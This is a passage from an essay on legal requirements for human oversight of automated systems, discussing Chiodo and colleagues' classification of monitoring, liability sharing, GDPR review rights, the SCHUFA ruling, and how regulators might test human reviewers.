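A system has "trivial monitoring" if it gives the person no real questions to answer, "endpoint action" if it gives one and returns the answer as its result, and "involved interaction" if it gives several. A route planner, for instance, might offer a driver one route to accept or refuse, offer a choice of routes, or plan the journey with the driver step by step. Twenty yes-or-no questions could distinguish about a million routes, which is far too many for anyone to choose from in a list.

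Chiodo and colleagues sort failures into five groups: the machine, the workflow, the interface between machine and person, the person, and outside pressures such as bad laws. The Uber crash had failures in all five. Chiodo and colleagues read the law's words "effective" and "meaningful" as requiring more than trivial monitoring, and they recommend involved interaction where possible.

Their classification helps to expose approvers whose only influence is a veto. But it treats answers as instant, which hides an important difference in safety systems. Approvers and supervisors who can only allow or stop an action both count as trivial monitoring, yet an action is blocked if an approver doesn't answer and goes ahead if a supervisor doesn't. In the earlier calculation, this made about a fourfold difference to missed dangers.

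More questions also take more time. The robotaxis that waited at dark junctions in San Francisco had sent sensible questions, but too many at once. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that long interactions can tire people, but their preference for more questions is based on theory and has not been tested in a trial, as meal announcements have.

They also describe a trade-off. A long exchange leaves a record that helps to explain the result, but makes it harder to tell which answer caused the harm. They call this unavoidable, which is probably too strong. When a remote worker wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals, the record made the error easy to find. For cases where nobody can separate the causes, they suggest that courts might share liability in proportion, as British judges did in 2006 for workers whom several employers had exposed to asbestos. (Parliament soon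 made each employer liable for the full amount.)

### What a named person can still offer

Defenders of required oversight can accept much of this and still want a named person to explain decisions, hear objections and correct mistakes. Under the GDPR, people subject to certain automated decisions can ask for human intervention and contest the result. That would help someone told to isolate because of a Bluetooth signal through a wall, but not passengers on an aircraft, because an appeal helps only when the harm is slow or reversible.

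Rules can also specify what makes human review more than a token step. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* quotes guidance from EU data protection authorities that the reviewer must have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all available data. Courts can enforce this. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a score could itself be an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily, even though the lenders formally made the final decision.

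The same paper describes an English local authority that used software to predict which older people were likely to fall. One proposal was that a practitioner read the case notes of everyone flagged and confirm or reject each prediction. That could remove false alarms, but it would not find anyone the software had wrongly left out. The law also protects people the software rated low-risk, and reviewing all of them by hand would defeat the purpose of the software. Checking a random sample of them would take less work and would at least show how many the software missed.

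An inspector can check a reviewer's time, information and authority, which makes them better legal requirements than awareness of bias. A regulator could ask for the response times of real staff, a list of the information they have that the machine lacks, and the number of times they have overruled it. A low number of overrulings might only mean that the machine was usually right, so the regulator would also need to insert known errors on a simulator and count how many the staff caught.

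IEC 61511 requires companies to identify who is responsible for each stage of a safety system's life, from the first hazard study to maintenance, so accountability need not rest with the person on shift. The same approach applied to the 737 MAX would identify who was responsible for the decision to let MCAS act on data from one sensor.
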